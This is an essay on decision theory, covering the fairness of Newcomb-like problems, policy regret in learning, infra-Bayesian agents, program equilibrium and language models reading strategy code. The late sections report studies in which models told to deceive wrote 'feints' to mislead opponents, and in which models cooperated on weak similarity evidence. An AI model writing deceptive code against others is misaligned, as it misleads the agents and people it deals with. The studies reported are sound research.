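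When every procedure loses in some environments, we can still rank procedures by weighting the environments and comparing average rewards. One established measure of intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own weights. But how simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and changing the language can reverse the ranking. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left-hand button. In some language, by far the simplest environment is one that gives a reward of 0 for ever if the agent presses left first, and 1 for ever otherwise. If that environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also show that every computable policy, including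 doing nothing, comes as close as we like to the top score under some choice of weights.

These languages are unnatural, and one could demand a natural one. A language might count as natural if a short program can translate it into some standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter also describe an attempt to derive a natural choice from how easily different languages can simulate one another, which failed because the distribution it required doesn't exist.

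They attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to act before it has learned much, so it relies on its initial weights and may never try the actions that would correct them. An agent that explores enough can approach the best achievable average performance whatever its initial weights, but it must sometimes take actions it expects to be disastrous. It could also meet this standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, because it could then do no better.

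## What a learning agent can guarantee when its environment responds to its policy

Gloria does well because she knows the payoff map from the start. A learning agent has to discover how its environment works by acting in it, so it can do badly in a fair problem just because it hasn't learned enough. Learning theorists therefore compare an agent's total payoff over many rounds with what some fixed alternative would have earned, and ask whether the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. For some classes of environment, they can prove that no agent meets this standard in every environment in the class.

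### Two kinds of regret

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes a game of *T* rounds. In round *t* the learner picks an action *x*ₜ and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. An "adversary", which need not be hostile, sets the losses and can base them on everything the learner has done so far. The learner sees only the losses it suffers.

The usual measure, **regret**, compares the learner with the best single action *y*, but keeps the adversary's reactions as they were:

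Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *y* of Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*).

**Policy regret** lets the adversary react to *y* as well:

Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *y* of Σ *f*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*).

If the learner randomises, both formulas use its average loss. A guarantee is useful if it is sublinear, meaning the regret grows more slowly than *T*.

A learner can have no ordinary regret but high policy regret, or the reverse. Suppose a Newcomb predictor fills the opaque box in the first round, and afterwards only if the player took one box in the previous round. A learner who always takes both boxes has no ordinary regret, because taking one box would have earned $1,000 less each round with the same contents. But its policy regret averages nearly $999,000 a round, because a player who always took one box would have received $1,000,000 every time. That player has no policy regret, but $1,000 of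 ordinary regret a round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret, and in this simple case it need not.

Ordinary regret in effect applies the opportunity defence round by round. Arora and colleagues object that a learner can keep it low by making the alternatives look bad. If some action gives every option a loss of 1 in the next round, a learner who repeats that action loses as much as possible, but its regret stops growing.

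A causal theorist can accept this objection and prefer policy regret in the example above, because yesterday's choice causes today's contents. The dispute over Newcomb's problem arises again only when the environment responds to the learner's current policy.

### A first move that cannot be undone

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adversary with unlimited memory. Suppose a learner chooses between a red button and a blue one in each round. It must press one of them first with probability at least one half, say the red one. The adversary assigns no loss in the first round. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the learner's first press was red and 0 if it was blue, whichever button the learner presses then. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner's expected loss is at least 499.5, while pressing blue throughout would have led to no loss. Its ordinary regret is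 zero because both buttons have the same loss in each round.

A learner who chooses blue first does perfectly here but loses to the mirror-image adversary. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) contains the same construction for learners who choose whole policies, with an opponent whose behaviour depends forever on the learner's first policy.

This problem is action-determined, so it passes even the test that causal theorists favour. It rewards a lucky guess, as do the buddy environments that leave every policy undominated. The policy test allows such problems because it doesn't limit what an agent must know in advance.

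An adversary can also defeat a particular algorithm without permanently punishing it for a past action. EXP3, a popular learning algorithm, keeps a probability for each action and adjusts it according to past losses. An adversary can repeat EXP3's calculations and set each action's loss equal to its current probability. With ten actions, EXP3 moves towards choosing them equally often and keeps losing about 0.1 per round, whereas the loss per round from sticking to any one action would shrink to zero. This closely resembles drnickbone's ten-box problem, where Omega puts the prize in the box that a copy of the agent is least likely to choose.

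### Environments that forget

Useful guarantees are possible again if the adversary's memory is bounded, so that each loss depends only on the current action and the previous *m* actions. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt an ordinary learning algorithm to this setting. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds and gives the algorithm only the block's average loss. After the first *m* rounds of a block, the losses are the same as if the learner had always played that action, so most of the losses in the average are those of a constant policy.

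Suppose a million rounds are divided into blocks of 100, and the original algorithm's regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds it runs for. Each of the 10,000 blocks counts as one round for the algorithm, so, ignoring constant factors, its regret is about 100 blocks, or 10,000 rounds. With *m* = 1, the first round of each block adds at most another 10,000. The total is about 2% of the maximum possible loss. In general, the total grows like *T* to the power of two-thirds.

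Bounded memory also requires that the effects of mistakes fade. Arora and colleagues compare this requirement to an earlier result by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that learners can eventually master environments that allow quick recovery from mistakes.

In games between learners, an opponent that remembers only the last round can still punish for ever, by punishing whenever it sees that it punished in the round before. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) identify the general difficulty, that players can store information about the past in their own actions. They study a version of policy regret in which the alternative strategy can also react to the history of play. They prove that sublinear regret cannot be guaranteed unless that strategy changes slowly and both it and the opponents have imperfect memories.

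Their guarantees use a stronger condition on memory. For a given recent history, older events may change the chance of any action only by a factor that approaches 1 exponentially as those events recede. This rules out permanent grudges. It also rules out strict tit-for-tat, because one defection takes the player's chance of cooperating from 100% to zero, a larger change than the condition allows. Yet tit-for-tat is Liu and colleagues' own example of a strategy that ordinary regret undervalues. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players average 0.6 a round, against 0.2 for two defectors. A player who usually follows tit-for-tat and occasionally does the opposite can satisfy the condition.

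*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead lets the adversary remember everything but requires its total sensitivity to the past to stay within a limit that grows like √*T*. The red button exceeds that limit because it changes the loss in every later round.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies the setting closest to Newcomb's problem, in which the opponent responds to the learner's last *m* policies, including the current one. With *m* = 1, the opponent is a predictor who reads the policy the learner is about to use. Arora's learner keeps a list of models that fit the data, adopts the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them, and drops it once that model no longer fits the data. After each switch, it ignores the first *m* − 1 episodes while the opponent adjusts. Its policy regret grows like √*T*, apart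 from logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that no learner can improve on that rate.

Besides bounded memory, this guarantee needs three main conditions. A small change in the policy, as it appears to the opponent, must produce only a proportionately small change in the response. The learner's observations must be informative enough to distinguish rival models. The true model must be among those the learner considers. The policy test requires none of these. For example, a predictor who fills the box exactly when an agent is at least 90% likely to one-box treats agents with the same policy alike, but violates the first condition because its response jumps at 90%.

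### Learners that rate one action at a time

Many reinforcement learning systems keep a running estimate of the reward each action brings, rather than comparing policies, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens to such systems when rewards, and how one state leads to the next, depend on the learner's current policy as well as its action. In the paper's example, if a few self-driving cars drive cautiously on random days, nobody else notices and caution works well. Once other drivers know that the cars are always cautious, they cut in front.

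In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the learner takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The opaque box holds 10 when full, and the other box always holds 5. One-boxing pays 10*p* on average and two-boxing pays 10*p* + 5, while the learner's policy averages 5 + 5*p*.

| Chance of one-boxing | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Average for the policy |
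|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing always looks better by 5, so the learner does it more and more often, and its average falls from 10 towards 5. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy settles, the final policy must be **ratifiable**, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that policy. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here. A learner that stops exploring may instead settle on one-boxing before it has good estimates for two-boxing.

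The same learner can end up agreeing with EDT or with CDT, depending on whether the predictor can foresee the learner's random experiments. If the predictor foresaw every act with 99% accuracy, including those experiments, the learner would record averages of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and would learn to take one, as EDT recommends. Bell and colleagues note that this more common version is an ordinary learning problem.

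Both versions pass the policy test, provided that policies can include probabilities. A learner can also succeed in Bell and colleagues' problem, unlike in the red button problem. According to earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite, learners that estimate the value of whole policies usually find the best one. Their predictor also satisfies Arora's smoothness condition, because the chance of a full box changes exactly as much as the chance of one-boxing. If Arora's other conditions hold, a learner with sublinear policy regret must one-box in almost every episode. A causal theorist may still deny that policy regret is the right measure, but she can't object that sublinear policy regret is unattainable.

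Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that nearly always takes the action it rates highest, and explores less and less, can't settle on this policy, but one that favours the higher-rated action more gradually often can. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which even the gradual learner almost certainly never settles. The only ratifiable policy there is an even mix, and whenever the learner gets close to it, its updates move it away again.

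Results about learning in these environments mostly assume that rewards change continuously with the policy, which guarantees that a best policy and a ratifiable one both exist. A problem can pass the policy test without having either. For example, suppose a predictor looks at the probability *p* that the agent's policy gives to a particular action, and pays $1,000,000 × *p* if *p* is below 100% and nothing if it is exactly 100%. No policy is best, because the agent can always earn more by moving *p* slightly closer to 100%, but earns nothing if *p* reaches it.

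An environment can also respond to what the learner would have done after a different history. In one example from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment stores a copy of the agent and computes how the agent would act if all its past rewards had been zero. This environment still passes the policy test, but the learner may never see the situation its payoffs depend on.

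### The infra-Bayesian condition

Arora's guarantee requires the true model to be on the learner's list. That condition is hard to meet if the world contains the learner itself and other agents at least as complicated. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, uses hypotheses that describe the world only partly. Each hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the set. For example, a hypothesis in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) may set a minimum for what one recommended action will bring without restricting the results of any other action.

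*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies this to predictors. It defines a Newcombian problem as a rule that takes the agent's policy and its observations so far, and gives the probabilities of what it will observe next. Every such problem passes the policy test. The agent's hypothesis allows the predictor to have expected any policy. If the agent contradicts the prediction, the hypothesis treats that course of events as impossible and assigns it no loss. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box can therefore ignore the possibility that a perfect predictor expected it to take both, so its worst case is $1,000,000. The worst case for taking both is $1,000, so the agent takes one.

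This method works when the problem satisfies a condition called **pseudocausality**. There must be a best policy P such that, if agents following another policy Q never reach a situation where P and Q act differently, Q is also a best policy. Loosely, agents following a worse policy must sometimes reach a situation where P would have acted differently.

The table applies the condition to problems with perfect predictors, except where it mentions errors. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 on heads.

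| Problem | Where the better policy acts differently | Do agents with the worse policy get there? | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Choosing boxes | Always | Yes |
| Termite letter | On receiving the letter | Usually | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | When the coin lands heads | Half the time | Yes |
| Mechanical blackmail | On receiving the threat | Always | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, filled for those who would leave the $1,000 on seeing both full | On seeing both full | Never | No |
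| The same, but the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake | On seeing both full | Sometimes | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, driver foresees payment | In town | Never | No |

(The verdicts on blackmail and the hitchhiker follow from the definition. The essay itself works through the others.)

The transparent boxes show what goes wrong without the condition. Suppose an agent would take one box if it saw both full, and both boxes if it saw the larger one empty. The predictor should give it the million. But under the agent's hypothesis, the predictor may also have expected it to take both full boxes and left the larger one empty for that reason. The agent then takes both and gets $1,000, and nothing it has done contradicts the prediction. Its worst case is therefore $1,000, the same as if its policy were to take both boxes whatever it saw, so it has no reason to prefer the better policy.

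This difficulty disappears if the predictor occasionally errs and the agent plays many rounds. Suppose the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time. Each time, the agent takes one box and contradicts the supposed prediction. The chance of 500 rounds without such a contradiction is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the troublesome possibility soon carries almost no weight. In a single round, the agent would still be indifferent.

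A theorem in the essay shows that, when pseudocausality holds, an agent that optimises against this hypothesis does almost as well as the best policy, provided it plays repeatedly and cares enough about later rounds. Pseudocausality therefore adds to the policy test a requirement that the agent can learn from its own experience what it loses by following a bad policy. If nobody ever finds a lost wallet, this excludes the employer who hires applicants by what they would do with one. FDT still makes a recommendation in such cases, but it relies on the agent being told how the employer or the driver decides.

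*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. In a Newcomb's problem with payoffs of $1 and $10, the agent takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and both when it is below, which is the best policy in each case. But the agent started with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment confirms that the agent evaluates policies correctly, but not that it can discover a predictor.

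Aryal and colleagues' other experiments show that worst-case reasoning can increase regret when an ordinary Bayesian agent's beliefs are accurate. An agent chooses between two levers, and in risky worlds the lever that usually gives the higher reward occasionally loses the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, its median regret was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Their regret bounds are also still linear, so they don't yet provide the kind of guarantee that Arora proves under stronger assumptions.

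## Agents whose code or weights can be read

Whoever invents a problem decides whether its predictor responds to an agent's choices or to how she reaches them. The question becomes practical when the agent is a computer program that others can read, because they can respond to what the program chooses or to how it chooses.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. In their twin prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, if the programmers make the same move they predict the agent will make, it averages 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting.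 But if the programmers base their move on how the agent is written, two agents that behave alike could get different payoffs.

### Three ways to read a program

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a game in 2004 in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a **program equilibrium** if neither player could do better by submitting a different program (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary one-shot game, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Programs that read each other can also cooperate in equilibrium, and there are at least three ways to write programs that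 do so.

Tennenholtz's program, known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1.

Now suppose someone rewrites CliqueBot with different text but identical behavior. The new program has to store CliqueBot's original text and compare its input with that. CliqueBot compares its input with its own text, so a version with only a variable renamed would check for the new text instead. The program with the stored text makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent, so the two have the same policy. But against CliqueBot, the original gets 3, while the rewritten version gets 0 because it cooperates and CliqueBot defects. Playing against CliqueBot therefore fails the policy test.

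**Looking for a proof.** In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs like the cautious player described earlier, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will. DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), a later version by Andrew Critch and colleagues, considers only proofs up to a fixed length. If its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

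One might expect two DupocBots to defect, since each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. In fact they cooperate if the length limit is high enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate. (With a length limit, the argument also has to show that the proofs are short enough.)

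DupocBot's choice doesn't depend on how the other program is written, as long as there is a short proof of what that program does. But it can still treat two programs differently when they behave alike. Critch and colleagues left open how DupocBot fares against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settle this with a transposition argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. So if DupocBot found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, the swap would give an equally short proof that DupocBot defects. But DupocBot would cooperate after finding its proof, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if CupodBot finds a proof. Neither finds one, so DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot gets 0.

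A program that always cooperates gets 3 from DupocBot, even though it makes the same move as CupodBot in this game. If only a few programs may enter, someone could also write a table listing CupodBot's move against each of them. The table would have the same policy as CupodBot, but DupocBot could check the relevant entry and cooperate. DupocBot's move therefore depends on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour, so playing against it also fails the policy test.

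**Running the other program.** In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The 5% keeps two of these programs from simulating each other forever. Each run has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects averages 1.2 (5% of 5 plus 95% of 1), well below the 3 it could get by cooperating.

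This program passes the policy test because it uses only the other program's output. Rewriting the other program without changing its output makes no difference unless the new version is so slow that the simulation runs out of time.

| The other program | Exact-copy reader | Proof reader | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the reader | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Rewritten copy, short proof of what it does | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
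| Rewritten copy, no short proof | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates 5% of the time |

Duclaux and colleagues also consider readers who don't see the whole program. Each program instead receives probabilities for what the other program might be. If the probabilities identify the other program with certainty, the game is Tennenholtz's. It is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if the probabilities don't depend on what the other player submits. In their experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and also led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread.

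Where the probabilities come from also affects whether the game passes the policy test. If a reader learns about a program only from its answers to questions, programs with the same policy will look the same. If the reader learns only which company's model the program uses, it will treat a cooperative program like the others from that company, much as the predictor in an earlier example left the box empty for every economist.

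### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher devised Agent Simulates Predictor, the variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor can reliably foresee only simple agents. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, so it reasons from a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and abilities. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor. The problem then unfolds as follows:

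1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted.
2. The agent now knows whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason like this, so it has left the box empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000.

A one-line program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can work out its choice. An agent that can calculate the prediction seems to lose $999,000 by being more powerful. This problem affects updateless decision theory as well as CDT, because once the agent has calculated the prediction, the prediction no longer seems to vary with the agent's choice.

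Formal versions show that computing power isn't the whole explanation. They use two proof systems, Peano arithmetic and set theory. Set theory is stronger and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

In the first version, the predictor uses Peano arithmetic with no limit on the length of proofs, while the agent uses set theory with a limit. The agent can prove that the predictor's conclusions about it are correct. It can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

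In the second version, the agent and the predictor exchange systems. The agent has no limit on the length of its proofs, so it can follow the predictor's entire search and prove what is in the box. But it can't prove from its weaker axioms that the predictor's axioms are reliable. The best result it can prove is that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 if the box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty. The predictor can show with a short proof that the agent will take both in either case, so it leaves the box empty. Arguably, this agent is right to take both, since it can't prove that the predictor is correct.

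The problem fails the policy test for fairness because the predictor can't read every one-boxer equally well. Some people conclude that it isn't a proper decision problem. They think a problem should depend only on the agent's strategy, not on the procedure that produced it, because otherwise, for any theory, however silly, someone could write a problem that only that theory wins.

Others reply that real agents are part of the world they act in. That world might contain a copy of an agent's code with every name changed, running inside several layers of emulators, and no general method can detect such a copy. Soares and Fallenstein raise a similar difficulty for updateless decision theory, because an agent using it has to recognise that an opponent is running the same algorithm even if the opponent's code is obfuscated or written in another language.

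Defenders of the problem also point out that the prediction is still tied to the choice, since the predictor rewards simple agents that take one box and leaves the box empty for simple agents that take both. They add that over many rounds, a predictor that learned from earlier ones would eventually predict well from behaviour alone, and differences in code would stop mattering. But a much more powerful agent could work out each prediction and do the opposite, so the predictor might never learn.

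When judging a particular loss, it helps to compare the agent with an equally complex one that calculates the prediction, ignores it and takes one box. If the predictor could foresee that the second agent would take one box, the first lost the million because of what it was going to choose, and a one-boxer can count the loss against it. If the predictor would leave the box empty for both agents, the first lost because it was hard to predict.

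### Who gets nine dollars?

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who follows CDT will accept $1, because $1 is better than nothing, so a selfish proposer who can predict this offers $1. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, on Arbital, describes such a proposer meeting a responder that follows an updateless form of logical decision theory. The proposer simulates the responder's reaction to every offer from $1 to $9, finds that it refuses anything below $9, and therefore offers $9.

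The CDT responder gets $8 less because of how it would react to each possible offer, including those it never receives, not because it uses CDT. This proposer would also offer $9 to a one-line program that refuses anything less. The problem is therefore policy-determined but not decision-determined, like mechanical blackmail.

A proposer might instead look only for signs of causal reasoning and offer $1 to any program that calculates as CDT requires. Suppose one of these programs has an extra line that makes it refuse anything below $9. A proposer who ran the program would offer it $9. This one offers $1, the program refuses, and both players get nothing. Here the responder does get a worse offer because of how it reasons.

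*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a symmetrical version in which both players name an amount. Each gets the amount they named if the total is at most $10, and nothing otherwise. A player who follows logical decision theory (LDT) names $1 against a rock with "$9" painted on it, so the rock gets $9. Two LDT players can't average more than $5 each, because their positions are the same.

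An LDT player can't get the rock's $9 by turning itself into a rock. The LDT opponent in the essay gives in to a natural rock, but not to a player who has committed to naming $9 or to a robot built to do so. The rock gets $9 and the robot gets nothing, even though both name $9 whatever happens. One objection is that this opponent responds to algorithms. The essay answers that if playing against an LDT agent is an unfair problem, then LDT agents shouldn't count as fair agents either. That seems right about the essay's opponent, but an LDT agent doesn't have to behave like that.

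One proposed alternative is for the opponent to give in only some of the time. If someone demands $9, the opponent accepts the remaining $1 with a probability of 55%. Whoever demands $9 then averages $4.95, slightly less than they could get by asking for $5. The opponent can treat rocks, robots and reasoning agents alike, so playing against it passes the policy test. But it averages only $0.55 against a real rock, when it could have had $1 every time by always accepting.

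### Language models as readers

Language models can now read strategies written as programs, though they don't prove theorems about the programs or run them exactly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls the models "approximate interpreters" and uses them to build a practical form of program equilibrium.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed the programmers' comments and, in some versions, also changed the names in the code without changing what the programs did.

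| Model | Original names | Class names masked | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, answering directly | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |

This is close to the test with a rewritten program. The more accurate models did about as well with scrambled variable names, while Qwen 2.5 Coder's accuracy fell by almost 19 percentage points. A game that paid programs according to Qwen's predictions could therefore pay a program more or less because of its variable names. Even the more accurate models may make different predictions about some pairs of programs that differ only in their names, since a model's overall accuracy can stay the same while it gets different programs wrong. Models were also less accurate about programs that make random choices.

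Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. Before writing a new program, a player could see its opponent's previous program and how the earlier games had gone. The researchers told some players only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

The programs relied more on reading the opponent's code in the first stage than in later ones. After the first stage, the models mostly studied the earlier games and adapted between stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies resembling tit-for-tat. Only the players told to deceive wrote "feints" regularly. These were programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. Feints are a risk for any reader that judges a program by its appearance instead of running it.

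### Cooperating with something similar

Models can also respond to information about how similar another agent is to them, without seeing its code. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that its similarity to the other player was between 0% and 100%, in steps of 10%, and collected ten answers for each decision.

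Without any mention of similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

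The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, as CDT recommends. Others treated the score as the probability that both players would make the same choice. Most of these models assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperation is better above a score of 50% under the first assumption, but only above 75% under the second.

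These scores can also depend on more than the models' choices. Kundu and colleagues compute some of them by comparing the models' answers and explanations on standard tests. If the explanations count, two models that always make the same choices can get different scores because they reason differently. The source of the score made little difference to how much the models cooperated, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores. When models read another model's written reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. A model that cooperates on such weak evidence would be easy to exploit.

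### Asking models about Newcomb's problem

A more direct approach is to ask models what they would do in Newcomb-like problems. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7 and some of its other models, using questions that outside researchers designed to distinguish EDT from CDT. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT, a trend that Oesterheld and colleagues first reported in 2025.

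*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary from April 2026, argues that the trend may be towards another theory, since the questions don't test for FDT. It also reports that Opus 4.7 says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. In the comments, one of the people behind the question set agrees that EDT and FDT almost always give the same answer on it, so the results fit a trend towards either.

The commenter also examined the 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, excluding those that also measure something else. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of them, so Opus 4.7 was departing from both. Ordinary EDT disagreed with FDT and an updateless version of EDT on only two. One of the 13 resembles a smoking lesion problem in which, according to the commenter, both EDT and FDT recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining.

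Some questions measure more than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will train an agent to act more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but the model may just not have thought a warning was necessary.

A predictor who rewards a particular decision theory would need to know how a model reached its answers, and even a perfect set of answers wouldn't show that.

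### What the weights reveal

A language model's **weights** are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to an input. Having them helps much more with some of the three kinds of reading than with others.

It is easy to check whether two agents have identical weights, but this is a poor guide to whether they will act alike. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy of an agent needs the same base model, instructions, surrounding software and quantization (the precision with which a computer stores the weights). Two agents with identical weights may behave differently if one is told to cooperate and the other to defect. Storing an agent's weights at a slightly lower precision may leave its choices unchanged, but another agent that checks for exact copies would no longer recognise it as one.

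Proof is much harder. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner say that people can inspect programs and sometimes formally verify them, whereas neural weights are opaque. They didn't try to verify the programs their models wrote, and they consider it an open question whether machine-checkable safety proofs are possible for such programs. Even a proof about one of these programs would cover only that program, and the model that wrote it could submit a different one in the next stage.

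The weights are most useful for running the model. A predictor who has the weights, the instructions and everything else the agent will see can give a copy the same decision many times and count how often it takes one box. If the predictor uses only those counts, the problem passes the policy test. But the copy has to receive the same input as the real agent, or the counts will be for a different decision, as in Newcomb's Revenge.
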